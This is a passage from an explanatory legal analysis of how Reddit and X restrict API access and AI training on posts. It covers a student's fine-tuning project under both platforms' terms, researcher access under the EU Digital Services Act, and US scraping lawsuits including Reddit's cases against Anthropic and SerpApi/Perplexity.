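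The new price fell hardest on apps that sent requests all day for many readers. It was low for anyone who wanted the text only once. At 100 items a request, collecting the 6.25 billion posts and comments on Reddit up to April 2019 would take 62.5 million calls and cost $15,000 at the listed rate. Reddit's API never let a collector page through the whole archive, but at a price this low, the training clause protected Reddit's licensing business far more than the price did.

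Reddit cut off the Pushshift archive's access to its API on May 1, 2023, saying that Pushshift had violated its terms and had not answered repeated messages. Reddit restored access within weeks, but only for moderators it approved. Researchers lost the search service and had to use Reddit's own API or old copies of Pushshift's monthly files.

In May 2024 Reddit published its Public Content Policy, which sets limits on licensees. Reddit's CEO, Steve Huffman, told Axios (*Reddit CEO*, 2024) that commercial users should pay through "bespoke" arrangements, but that access might be free for researchers and organizations such as the Internet Archive. Buyers also had to agree not to build a competitor to Reddit or train AI that generates spam. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that Reddit published the rules because people thought a company that licensed its data could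 do whatever it wanted with it.

In the summer of 2024, Reddit changed its robots.txt file to disallow nearly all crawlers and began blocking unidentified ones. Within weeks, Google was the only large search engine still showing new Reddit posts. Reddit had said the Internet Archive would keep its access, but in August 2025 it restricted the Archive's Wayback Machine to Reddit's home page because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the Archive's copies.

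Reddit's Responsible Builder Policy of November 2025 ended self-service registration for its API. It required developers to get Reddit's approval before using the API at all, and barred them from training models on Reddit data without approval, even for non-commercial purposes. The 2023 terms had mentioned the rightsholders' permission, whereas the new policy leaves the decision on training to Reddit.

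**Closing the API.** In August 2026 Reddit said it would keep supporting limited public access to the API while it moved apps to its Developer Platform (Devvit). A Reddit administrator wrote of the change, "It honestly won't happen this year." Reddit's September 30 timetable kept the shutdown in 2027 but set an end date for the limited access, Rijo reports. It isn't clear who will lose access in the first cut-offs in January. TechCrunch understood them to cover every unregistered developer, whereas Reddit wrote of apps that had neither registered nor "responded to our outreach". The difference matters to a university still negotiating terms. Reddit also offered developers funding to move.

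Devvit apps run on Reddit's own servers, which suits a bot that helps moderators but is of little use to someone who wants to export a dataset. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit ends support for RSS feeds*, concludes that Reddit will charge for all access to its data.

### A student's project under both sets of terms

A master's student wants to build a model that answers questions the way people do in online discussions. The student plans to collect 200,000 comments through an API, fine-tune an openly available 7-billion-parameter model on them, and publish both the dataset and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

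**Getting access.** X requires the student to describe the project, and an honest description would include training, which X forbids. A vague description wouldn't permit it either, because any use outside the approved purpose is a breach. The student would also have to pay. In 2022 the 200,000 posts would have used 2% of one month's free academic allowance. On the $100 tier of 2023, collecting them would have taken 20 months.

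A student could no longer request public access to Reddit after October 2026. One with approved access could collect the comments quickly, since the free tier allows 2,000 full requests in 20 minutes, but in practice it takes longer because many threads are short. The comments would also be mostly recent. Oh and colleagues tested 18 current-affairs forums in June 2023 and found that the API returned far fewer posts older than about six months.

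X's ban on training foundation models covers fine-tuning as well as training from scratch, and it has no exception for students or non-commercial work. The agreement doesn't define "foundation model", but the student would have a weak argument that 7 billion parameters is too small to count by the standards of 2026. When Meta released its LLaMA models in 2023, it called them foundation language models, and the smallest had 7 billion parameters. Reddit also requires the student to get its approval before training, even for non-commercial work.

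**Publishing the dataset.** The student can't publish the text of posts from X. A list of 200,000 post IDs is well under the cap of 1.5 million, but everyone who downloads it must first agree to X's terms of service, privacy policy, developer agreement and developer policy, so a plain download link would break the rules. Transparency Certified's *Twitter* quotes an older policy that let academics share unlimited numbers of post IDs for non-commercial research. The current *Developer Policy* lets them share only as many as the research needs and requires X's written approval, except for peer review. However, *Restricted use cases* still mentions an unlimited allowance.

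Reddit's terms also prohibit publishing the text of posts. *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (2026), a study of 4 million posts, withheld their content for that reason and because users might later delete their posts. Other researchers have to download each post from its address. The student could also publish only a list of addresses, but the list would lose its value if Reddit closed the API and put its pages behind a login. Stanford's collection of paired Reddit answers includes the text, but it dates from before the 2023 terms took effect, so the student can't use it as a model.

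X's agreement doesn't mention model weights, but it defines "X Content" to include copies and derivative works of posts. If a trained model counted as a derivative work, the student couldn't give it to anyone and would have to delete it when the contract ended. Whether it counts is unsettled, as it is under the Creative Commons licence for Stack Exchange answers. On Reddit, whether the student can publish the weights depends on what the company approved. Anyone can put public weights to commercial use, so Reddit might well treat an open release as commercial even if the student earned nothing.

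The student has to keep removing posts that have been deleted from X for as long as the copy exists. A student who graduates and forgets the files on a university server has broken the terms, and this probably happens often. X could also ask for records going back up to two years.

The student could use other data. Stack Exchange answers are licensed for anyone to reuse with credit, and a student who already has a copy can publish the dataset under the same licence. The donated X posts in the Community Archive are also under an open licence, so the student could use them without a developer account, although X might object.

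### Researchers' access

API terms that restrict AI companies also restrict researchers who study the platforms. X limits publication as well as copying. Its *Developer Policy* requires developers to get written permission before publishing findings from its API about behaviour that violates X's rules, such as spam, harassment and coordinated propaganda, so a researcher who wants to use API data to report that X removes too little hate speech needs X's permission.

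Alongside its 2024 policy, Reddit opened a forum for researchers, r/reddit4researchers, and a partnership with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for analysing data without handing it over (ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy*). Researchers could still use the official API in 2026, as *The Wisdom of the Loudest* did for its posts and comments. However, Rijo lists academics among the groups who now need to move to Devvit or hold a paid agreement. Unless Reddit signs written agreements with universities, this falls well short of the free access Huffman described in 2024.

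The Meta Content Library lets approved researchers search public posts from Facebook and Instagram. It opened in late 2023 and became the main route to those posts after Meta closed CrowdTangle, an older monitoring tool, in August 2024. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes the conditions. A researcher can make up to 1,000 queries in any seven days. Analysis code often needs prior approval, many software libraries are off limits by default, and reviewers check results before researchers can export them. Researchers may not link the posts to other data without Meta's written consent. TikTok similarly bars researchers from combining its research data with outside information about particular users or devices.

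These conditions protect the people who wrote the posts better than allowing downloads would. They also make the library a poor place to build a conversational model, because a team would have to get its training software approved and have the weights reviewed before export.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal claim to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) requires these platforms to give eligible researchers access to public data without undue delay. Under Article 40(4), national regulators can approve researchers for access to data that is not public, and the detailed rules for this came into force in October 2025. By early 2026 the European Commission had not put Reddit on its list of very large platforms, so researchers had no claim to Reddit's data under Article 40.

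The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million on December 5, 2025, the Commission's first fine under the Act. About €40 million was for obstructing researchers. The Commission found that X's terms forbade eligible researchers to collect public data independently, for example by scraping, and that its application process created unnecessary barriers. The rest concerned X's paid blue ticks and its advertising database. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026. The Commission has also provisionally found that Meta and TikTok made data access too burdensome for researchers.

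Researchers have gone to court to get platform data. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit group in Berlin, obtained an order against X in February 2025 for public data about the German election. After the election, the court dismissed the application because the matter was no longer urgent. A right of access is of limited use for studying an election campaign if it takes months to enforce.

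Article 40 would not help the master's student, because it covers research into systemic risks in the EU, such as disinformation or harm to minors, not research into answering questions in a friendly manner. X also forbids researchers who receive data under the article from sharing it, or anything derived from it, with people outside their approved application, except with regulators or where the law requires it. Someone who fine-tuned a model to detect election propaganda might qualify for access to the posts, but could not publish the dataset and perhaps not the model.

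### The platforms' reasons and the replies

Huffman argued in 2023 that Reddit was paying for other people's businesses. Platformer's *Reddit goes dark* quotes him as saying that Reddit, unlike some of the apps, was not profitable, and reports his claim that supporting apps such as Apollo cost it tens of millions of dollars a year. A company can fairly charge heavy users for its servers, and some of those apps did take readers away from Reddit's advertisements. But cost doesn't explain a ban on training. When a student downloads 200,000 comments, Reddit pays almost nothing, and it pays the same whether the student uses them to make a chart or train a model.

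Reddit and X both present their rules as privacy protection for users, and the clauses on sensitive traits and surveillance do forbid some harmful uses. The platforms apply the ban on training unevenly, though. X excepts Grok, so its sister company can train on posts that a university can't. X could answer that it knows which users have opted out and which posts they have deleted, so it can respect those choices in its own training, whereas it can't supervise thousands of outside developers. That would justify requiring developers to honour opt-outs and deletions, but not banning training by developers who already do.

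Reddit ended its RSS feeds, citing "large-scale scraping and automated abuse". Readers lost the feeds for forums they did not moderate and got no replacement. Scraping is a real burden, but nobody can post spam through a read-only feed. Similarly, a rule against automated posting through the API would deal with spam bots without affecting researchers who only download.

Money explains more of the pattern, since Reddit's restrictions arrived alongside its paid deals and X's ban followed its sale to an AI company. In October 2026, Huffman told Axios that Reddit was restricting access to protect users' experience and its advertising business, and to guard against scrapers. In *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, Heer (2026) replied that only two of these three reasons seemed believable, and objected that Reddit would not be paying the people whose contributions it was guarding.

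Wanting to be paid is a legitimate reason for these restrictions, and a platform that can't earn from its archive may stop hosting it. But both companies leave authors out of the decision. Someone on X who is willing to let a student train a model on their posts can't permit it through the API, because the developer agreement makes no exception for posts whose authors agree.

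## Whether platform terms can be enforced: the US court cases

A platform that catches a developer breaking its API terms can cancel the developer's key the same day. It has to go to court if it wants money for posts already copied, or if the collector never had a key. Users own the copyright in their posts, and a platform with a non-exclusive licence can't sue for copyright infringement. Platforms have therefore relied on contract law, computer-access law and several narrower claims. US courts have been ruling on these for more than twenty years, with mixed results.

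### Contract, by click or by browsing

Someone who registers for an API clicks a button beside the terms, and US courts routinely treat that click as agreement to the terms, even if the person did not read them. The master's student who wanted 200,000 comments would be in this position.

Many sites link at the foot of the page to terms that supposedly bind everyone who uses the site, including visitors who never click to accept them. Courts enforce such terms only against visitors who knew about them or were shown a conspicuous notice, and who then did something that showed agreement. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to hold a customer to terms linked close to the checkout button, because nothing on the page told him that buying meant accepting them.

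Companies that scrape websites often know the sites' terms, even though their programs collect the data automatically. Verio, a web services company, used a program to query the domain registrar Register.com every day for the contact details of new customers. Each reply came with terms against using the details for mass marketing. Verio argued that it had not agreed to the terms because they arrived after the data. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the federal appeals court in New York rejected this argument, comparing Verio to a customer who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day and sees the price only on the way out. The customer may owe nothing for the first apple, but knows the price on later visits. A letter telling a scraper to stop has a similar effect, because the platform can then prove that the scraper knew the terms.

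The terms also have to cover what the collector did. Meta sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data, for collecting public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data had accounts on both and had accepted their terms, but Meta had no evidence that it scraped while logged in. In January 2024 Judge Edward Chen, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, held that the terms governed what people do as users of the service, so they did not forbid logged-out scraping of public pages. Meta dropped the rest of the case the next month.

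Judge Chen was interpreting the wording of Meta's terms, so another platform could write terms that cover every visitor. Reddit's user agreement is meant to apply to visitors without accounts, including bots. A platform with such terms still has to prove that a logged-out visitor agreed to them.

### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against hacking, lets the owner of a computer sue someone who accesses it "without authorization". LinkedIn invoked the law in 2017 when it ordered hiQ Labs to stop scraping public profiles. hiQ, which used the profiles to predict which employees were likely to leave their jobs, sued LinkedIn to keep its access.

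The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ in 2019. The Supreme Court then told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which had compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ again in April 2022, reasoning that a page anyone can open has no gate. Because the court was only deciding whether to keep a temporary order in place, it found that hiQ had raised serious questions but did not settle them. It also said that platforms might have other claims against scrapers, including breach of contract.

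LinkedIn later won its contract claim against hiQ, though people often cite the case as the one that made scraping legal. In November 2022 the trial judge ruled that hiQ's scraping had broken the user agreement it accepted as a LinkedIn user. The following month hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. The settlement also covered claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over fake accounts that hiQ's contractors had used to reach pages behind a login.

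Reddit did not include a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act claim in its case against Anthropic. After hiQ v. LinkedIn, such a claim over public pages would have been weak in California, and a federal claim would have put the case in federal court. The act would become more useful to Reddit if it adopted the login-only version of its site it planned to test in late 2026, because a scraper using false accounts would then be bypassing a login requirement.

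### Trespass to servers

Trespass to chattels is a claim against people who interfere with someone else's movable property, and US courts have applied it to computers since the 1990s. In California, the owner must show that the interference harmed the computer or how it works. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent emails criticizing the company to thousands of its staff, because the emails had neither damaged nor slowed Intel's computers.

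This makes trespass a poor claim against a careful scraper. A few requests a second do not measurably slow a site built for a hundred million daily visitors. The claim better suits a platform that can show that scraping caused crashes or a large bill for traffic.

### Bypassing technical protection

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and selling tools for doing so. Congress was thinking of copy-protected films and software. The law appeals to platforms because anyone injured by the bypassing can sue, and damages range from $200 to $2,500 for each bypass.

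The measure has to restrict access, and robots.txt, a file of instructions that bots can ignore, does not. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had violated the act by ignoring the file. Sookman (2025) describes this as the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from programs, raise a harder question because they do stop some visitors.

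### Unfair competition and unjust enrichment

Platforms usually add broader claims under state law. In a claim of unjust enrichment, the plaintiff argues that the defendant has kept a benefit it should in fairness pay for. California's unfair competition law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. A platform can bring either claim without showing that the defendant broke a contract or bypassed a technical barrier. Because these claims are so broad, they can easily amount to copyright claims under another name, and defendants usually argue that they do.

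### Copyright preemption

Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, a state-law claim that meets two conditions. The work must be of a kind that copyright covers, and the right claimed must be equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distributing the work. Posts easily meet the first condition, so the outcome depends on the second. A claim survives if, beyond copying, the plaintiff has to prove an "extra element" that changes the nature of the claim.

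A forum's terms might forbid visitors to send more than ten requests a second or to copy any post. The limit on requests protects the forum's servers and has little to do with copyright. The ban on copying gives the forum a power that already belongs to the people who wrote the posts. The forum could reply that the visitor's promise not to copy is an extra element.

US appeals courts disagree about whether a contract that restricts copying can be enforced separately from copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence against a man who had put a commercial telephone directory online, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who make it, whereas copyright binds everyone. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the appeals court in New York rejected a similar argument from Genius, a lyrics website whose terms forbade commercial copying. Genius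 had hidden a pattern of apostrophes in its transcriptions, and the pattern turned up in Google's search results. It still lost, because its complaint was about copying and it didn't own the copyright in the lyrics.

X's suit against Bright Data raised another kind of preemption. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup, in the same court as Chen, dismissed claims that Bright Data had broken X's terms by scraping and selling public posts. Alsup found that X had not plausibly alleged harm to its servers, so the claims about access failed. The claims about copying and selling failed because they conflicted with the purposes of copyright law, a separate ground from the two-part test. X's users own their posts, but X's terms would have let it block copying that those users might welcome or that the public has a right to do.

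This is called conflict preemption. Alsup later let X amend its complaint, so the ruling left open whether X could succeed with better evidence of strain on its servers. The ruling doesn't bind other judges, and several have since had to consider the same question in Reddit's cases.

### Reddit's case against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in a San Francisco state court on June 4, 2025. In its *Motion to Remand* (2025), Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited its site without permission, that Anthropic trained Claude on what they collected, and that Anthropic refused the kind of licence that Google and OpenAI had signed. Anthropic disputed the claims and said it would defend itself, according to *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI* (O'Brien, 2025).

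The oldest evidence is the 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, which describes training on preference pairs made from Reddit votes. It shows that Anthropic used Reddit comments, but not who copied them from the site. Pushshift's archive was open to anyone at the time. If Anthropic got its 2021 data from an archive, it would be hard to argue that it accepted Reddit's terms by visiting Reddit to collect those posts.

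The evidence about 2024 is more direct. In July, an Anthropic spokesperson said Reddit had been on the company's block list for web crawling since mid-May. Reddit says its logs show that Anthropic's bots visited more than 100,000 times in the following months. If the logs are right, Anthropic kept visiting after it knew Reddit objected, much as Verio kept returning to Register.com's database.

The same number is weak evidence of harm to the servers. A registered developer on Reddit's free API tier could send 100,000 requests in about 17 hours without exceeding the rate limit. Reddit points out that it pays for page delivery by volume, so every visit costs it something, but visits on this scale can't have cost much. The earlier scraping may have been much heavier, but Reddit would have to prove that.

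Reddit also says that Anthropic has no means of honouring deletions, so a post that a user later removed might remain in its data and models. Reddit bases this partly on Claude's answer that it couldn't know whether its training data included deleted posts. Reddit similarly relies on Claude's statement that it was trained on Reddit data. A language model can't inspect its training set, so these answers prove little. Anthropic's own records would be far better evidence, and Reddit could obtain them if the case reaches the stage where the parties exchange documents.

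Reddit brought five claims, all under California law. In March 2026 a federal judge, Trina Thompson, treated each as different from copyright. The table lists each claim with her reasons, as Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026) describe them.

| Claim | What Reddit alleges | The extra element |
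|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Anthropic accepted the user agreement by visiting, then scraped posts and exploited them commercially | The agreement restricts methods of access and conduct that impairs the site |
| Unjust enrichment | Anthropic took for nothing what its competitors pay for | Anthropic allegedly bypassed safeguards and misrepresented its compliance |
| Trespass to chattels | Anthropic's bots used up server capacity | The same bypassing of safeguards |
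| Interference with contract | Anthropic kept Reddit from honouring its privacy obligations to users | Users' privacy is a different interest from control over copying |
| Unfair competition | Anthropic trespassed, interfered and made false statements about its scraping | Each kind of misconduct requires proof of more than copying |

### Why a federal judge heard a state case

Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025. It argued that all of Reddit's claims except trespass and part of the unfair competition claim were really about copying, so they were copyright claims that only a federal judge could hear. Reddit did not own the copyrights, so a ruling that this was a copyright case would probably have ended most of it. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer, said in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* that Reddit wanted to avoid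 "a pure copyright fight because those claims are harder to prove".

Mediation on August 1, 2025 failed, and Reddit asked the federal court to send the case back to state court. Its argument depended on the difference between ordinary and complete preemption. Ordinary preemption is a defence that a defendant can raise in any court. Complete preemption is much rarer and turns a state claim into a federal one, so only it could justify moving the case to federal court. The Ninth Circuit has never decided whether the Copyright Act completely preempts state claims. Trial judges in the circuit have borrowed the two-part test to decide the question, and they resolve any doubt in favour of the state court.

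At the hearing on March 24, 2026, Anthropic's lawyer, Ragesh Tangri, argued that scraping is equivalent to copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Primed to Remand Reddit's Anthropic AI Scraping Suit* (2026). *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the transcript that Anthropic's side also agreed with the judge that the user agreement lets bots visit but not scrape. Together, these positions imply that the agreement does little more than forbid copying.

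Thompson disagreed and returned the case to state court in an order entered on March 30. She accepted that Reddit's content was the kind of work copyright covers, so Anthropic met the first part of the test. On the second part, she held that the claims went beyond copying and concerned, among other things, "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access".

The order decides which court will hear the case, and neither side has won yet. Although Thompson wrote that Anthropic was "contractually bound" by the user agreement and that Reddit had "met its burden of proof" on interference with contract, she was relying on Reddit's allegations and had heard no witnesses. Rijo notes that Anthropic's lawyer made the same objection at the hearing, calling the supposed contract "an allegation of a bargain". Whether a bot's visit amounts to agreement is still undecided.

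### Back in the state court

Anthropic raised preemption again in June 2026, this time as an ordinary defence. It filed a demurrer, which asks the court to dismiss a case because the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if every alleged fact were true. MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026) quotes its argument that Reddit seeks rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those in the Copyright Act. "Equivalent" refers to the two-part test that Thompson applied, while "in conflict" points to the reasoning that defeated X. As Reddit had told the federal court, conflict preemption can never justify moving a case there, so Thompson's order leaves that defence available.

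Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court heard nearly two hours of argument on August 12, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (2026) reported that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but did not indicate how he would rule. In late September, Rijo wrote that Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations on the merits.

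Kahn could accept some of Reddit's claims and reject others, following Alsup's distinction between how Bright Data got access to the posts and what it did with them. That would greatly affect how much Reddit could recover. If only the claims about access survive, Reddit's losses are mainly the cost of serving the bots. If the ban on commercial use also survives, Reddit can ask for the licence fee it would have charged, and Google reportedly pays $60 million a year. Reddit's contract claim covers both access and commercial use, and the ban on commercial use looks much more like a copyright owner's right than the restrictions on access do.

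The privacy argument may give Reddit a way around this problem, since copyright law does not deal with deletion. One weakness is that the requirement that buyers honour deletions comes from a policy Reddit could loosen. Reddit says its privacy policy is part of the user agreement and contains promises to users, but it will have to identify a promise that Anthropic's conduct caused it to break.

### Why the rulings on books don't decide the case

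Fair use is the rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup ruled that training Claude on copyrighted books was fair use. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported that he did not excuse Anthropic's copying of pirated books and that this claim would proceed toward trial. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claim.

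A successful fair use defence means that the copying did not infringe copyright, but it doesn't release anyone from a contract. A museum visitor who agreed not to take photographs breaks that agreement by photographing a painting, even one that is out of copyright. Reddit used the example of a bookshop, arguing that whether Anthropic may steal books is a separate question from whether it may train on books it has acquired lawfully.

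The comparison assumes that scraping a public page is like theft, which is the point in dispute. *Bartz* supports Reddit's distinction, since Alsup considered how Anthropic got its copies separately from what it did with them. But the pirated copies were a copyright problem, whereas Reddit's complaint about access rests on its terms.

Fair use can still affect a contract claim through preemption. One of Alsup's objections to X's terms was that they would forbid copying that fair use permits. On that reasoning, if training on public posts is fair use, a platform's ban on it interferes with a freedom that Congress gave the public. This argument is weaker for an API developer who clicked "agree", because people can generally promise not to do things the law allows.

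*Bartz* concerned books, so the court did not decide whether training on forum posts is fair use. The four statutory factors (the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work) would probably favour the developer in most cases. Developers copy posts whole, which counts against them. But Alsup found training highly transformative, meaning that it put the books to a new purpose, and most posts are factual or conversational and have no market of their own. Fair use would be harder to establish if a model repeated a post almost word for word. Users might argue that Reddit's deals prove there is a market for posts as training data. Alsup rejected that argument for books, and it is awkward for Reddit's users because the payments go to Reddit.

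### Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity

In its second case, filed in October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and three data-scraping businesses, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit (2025) alleges that the three businesses scraped its posts from Google's search results rather than from Reddit's own site, and that they collected almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit says it tested Perplexity by publishing a post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

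The defendants had not visited Reddit for these posts, so a claim based on its user agreement would have been difficult, and Reddit relied mainly on the DMCA. Google protects its results with SearchGuard, which uses CAPTCHAs and other tests to keep out automated visitors. Reddit says the scrapers got past it by disguising their programs as people. Perplexity replied that the DMCA doesn't make a company liable for merely buying scraped data, and mocked the "daisy chain" of steps between itself and any wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026).

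On July 31, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan let most of the case go ahead. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) gives his reasons. SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any person can read. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a front door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. He also found it plausible that Perplexity itself had bypassed SearchGuard, because it allegedly set up and ran the searches using SerpApi's tool.

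Ownership was again a problem for Reddit. The DMCA protects a technical measure only if it operates with the copyright owner's authority. Reddit owns some copyrights because it wrote tens of thousands of the site's posts and comments itself. For everyone else's posts, it relied on a chain of permissions: users license their posts to Reddit, and Reddit's contract with Google requires Google to protect them. Engelmayer accepted that this general authority could cover SearchGuard, although no Reddit user had ever approved it.

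Engelmayer dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims, holding that copyright law preempted them. He found that they were essentially about copying, and that bypassing SearchGuard did not add a qualitatively different element. Four months earlier, Thompson had treated bypassing safeguards as such an element in Reddit's unjust enrichment claim against Anthropic. The cases differ in their facts and state law, and Thompson was deciding only whether the case belonged in federal court. Even so, two federal judges answered a very similar question differently, so a platform that relies on these broader claims can't predict the result.

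Engelmayer had to decide only whether Reddit's allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim. Reddit must still prove that SerpApi did what it alleges and that Perplexity took part. The minimum damages of $200 for each act of bypassing would total almost $600 billion if each of the three billion pages counted as one act. A court is unlikely to award that much, but the figure gives a defendant a strong reason to settle.

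### How Google lost a similar claim

Less than two weeks before Engelmayer's ruling, a federal judge in California had dismissed Google's DMCA claim against SerpApi, with permission to refile. Although Google owns SearchGuard, it doesn't own most of what appears in its search results, and it had alleged only in general terms that it held licences from people who do. The judge wanted facts about the terms of those licences.

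Reddit's complaint had supplied such facts, describing specific limits on how partners could use its posts and a duty to guard them against unauthorised access. Engelmayer distinguished the Google ruling on this ground, so the two decisions are less contradictory than their results suggest. Google could refile with the terms of its contracts, including the one with Reddit, and might then succeed. The judges may also disagree about the law, since neither has to follow the other, and an appeal could overturn either ruling. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that a company that documents its licence terms carefully is better placed to bring such a claim. This favours large platforms with paying partners over a small forum that has only a bot check and no licensees.

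### A registered developer and an anonymous scraper

Suppose two people each collect the same 200,000 Reddit comments to fine-tune a model without Reddit's approval. One registers for the API and clicks "agree", while the other writes a program that reads public pages without logging in.

| Legal claim | Registered API developer | Logged-out scraper |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Agreed by clicking, so the terms on training and deletion apply | Reddit must prove that the scraper knew of the terms and accepted them by visiting |
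| Computer-access law | A risk after Reddit cancels the key, if the developer gets back in by other means | Weak in California while the pages are public |
| Trespass to servers | Unlikely within the rate limit | Requires proof that the program impaired the servers |
| Bypassing protection | Doesn't normally arise | Possible if the program defeats a CAPTCHA, but not for ignoring robots.txt |
| Preemption defence | Weaker, because of the express promise | Stronger, especially against a ban on copying |

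A developer who asked for access is therefore easier to sue than a scraper. Reddit also knows the developer's name and has a log of every request, while the scraper may be hard to identify and in another country. A student is more likely to lose access or have to delete the data than to be sued, since a lawsuit would cost Reddit more than it could recover. X has tried to make suits against scrapers worthwhile by setting damages in its user terms at $15,000 for each million posts that someone takes in a day without permission. A court would have to decide whether a logged-out visitor had agreed to those terms.

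The scraper's legal advantage shrinks as scraping grows. A company that scrapes at scale usually has to evade blocks, and it receives letters telling it to stop, both of which strengthen the claims against it.

### The open web

Mike Masnick writes in Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) that he first thought the SerpApi case was another predictable fight over AI training data, but changed his mind when he read Reddit's complaint. SerpApi's founder, Julien Khaleghy, objects in SerpApi (2026) that Reddit wants to monetise what people posted "publicly, freely, and in good faith". SerpApi sells scraped search results, so it has a commercial interest in keeping the web open.

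The objection is strong regardless of who makes it. Anyone can read the posts without an account, and Reddit owns almost none of them. If putting a CAPTCHA in front of such a page is enough to invoke copyright law, a website can decide which programs may read text that belongs to other people. That would put archivists, researchers and journalists who check search results at risk, along with Perplexity. Search engines themselves grew by copying pages without a license.

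Reddit replies that a site can be open to people without being open to every machine. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, argued when the Anthropic case began that AI companies should not take people's content without clear limits on its use. Engelmayer gave some weight to the effect on users, accepting that evading Reddit's deletion feature could plausibly damage the company's reputation because the feature helps people speak candidly about subjects such as addiction and fertility.

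That is a good argument against a company that keeps showing posts after people have removed them, but it doesn't justify applying the same rule to a research group that checks for deletions every night. US appeals courts disagree about whether a DMCA claim requires a connection between bypassing a technical barrier and infringing copyright. Engelmayer didn't settle this, since he thought Reddit had shown a connection. Requiring a connection would protect many archivists, journalists and researchers, because their copying is often fair use. It might also protect AI developers, if courts extend the *Bartz* ruling to posts.

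### Why the people who wrote the posts rarely sue

Authors have the copyright claims that the platforms lack, but hardly any sue. If Reddit's licence covers the training that Google and OpenAI do on Reddit posts under their deals, authors can sue only unlicensed collectors. The author of an American work must register it before suing. The US Copyright Office offers a group registration for short online writings, which covers up to 50 pieces for $65. Each piece must have at least 50 words, and all must have been published within the same three months. Many comments are too short, and someone who wrote 500 answers about bicycle repair over ten years would need dozens of applications.

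Late registration also greatly reduces what a copyright owner can recover. An owner who registered in time can ask for between $750 and $30,000 per work without proving any loss, and more if the infringement was wilful. One who registers later can recover only actual losses and the infringer's profits from the work, which would be tiny for a single post. The *Bartz* settlement pays about $3,000 a book but covers only books that their owners had registered in time.

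A class action would spread the legal costs, but a class of forum users would be difficult to assemble. Each member would have to show that a particular post was theirs and that the developer had copied it, and most developers don't publish their training data. Members would also have to give up their anonymity, at least to lawyers and the court. US courts generally expect plaintiffs to use their real names, and a judge has to approve any exception. A woman who posted about her marriage on a survivors' forum under a pseudonym would need that approval before she could safely sue a company for copying her post.

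## When posts are personal data: European and US privacy rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an author who could never pursue a copyright suit another source of protection. It binds organisations that collect, store or train on personal data, whoever owns the text. The author can complain to a national data protection authority for free, without registering the posts or hiring a lawyer. US privacy laws give the same author much less protection, mainly because they exempt most public posts.

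### Why a pseudonymous post can be personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. An online identifier such as an account name can be enough to make someone identifiable. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the collector or someone else is reasonably likely to use to find out who they are.

A man might post 500 answers about bicycle repair under an invented name, mentioning his town in one, his job in a hospital pharmacy in another, and the twins he takes to school by cargo bike in a third. No single detail identifies him, but together they probably point to one man. The platform may also be able to trace him through the IP addresses it logs.

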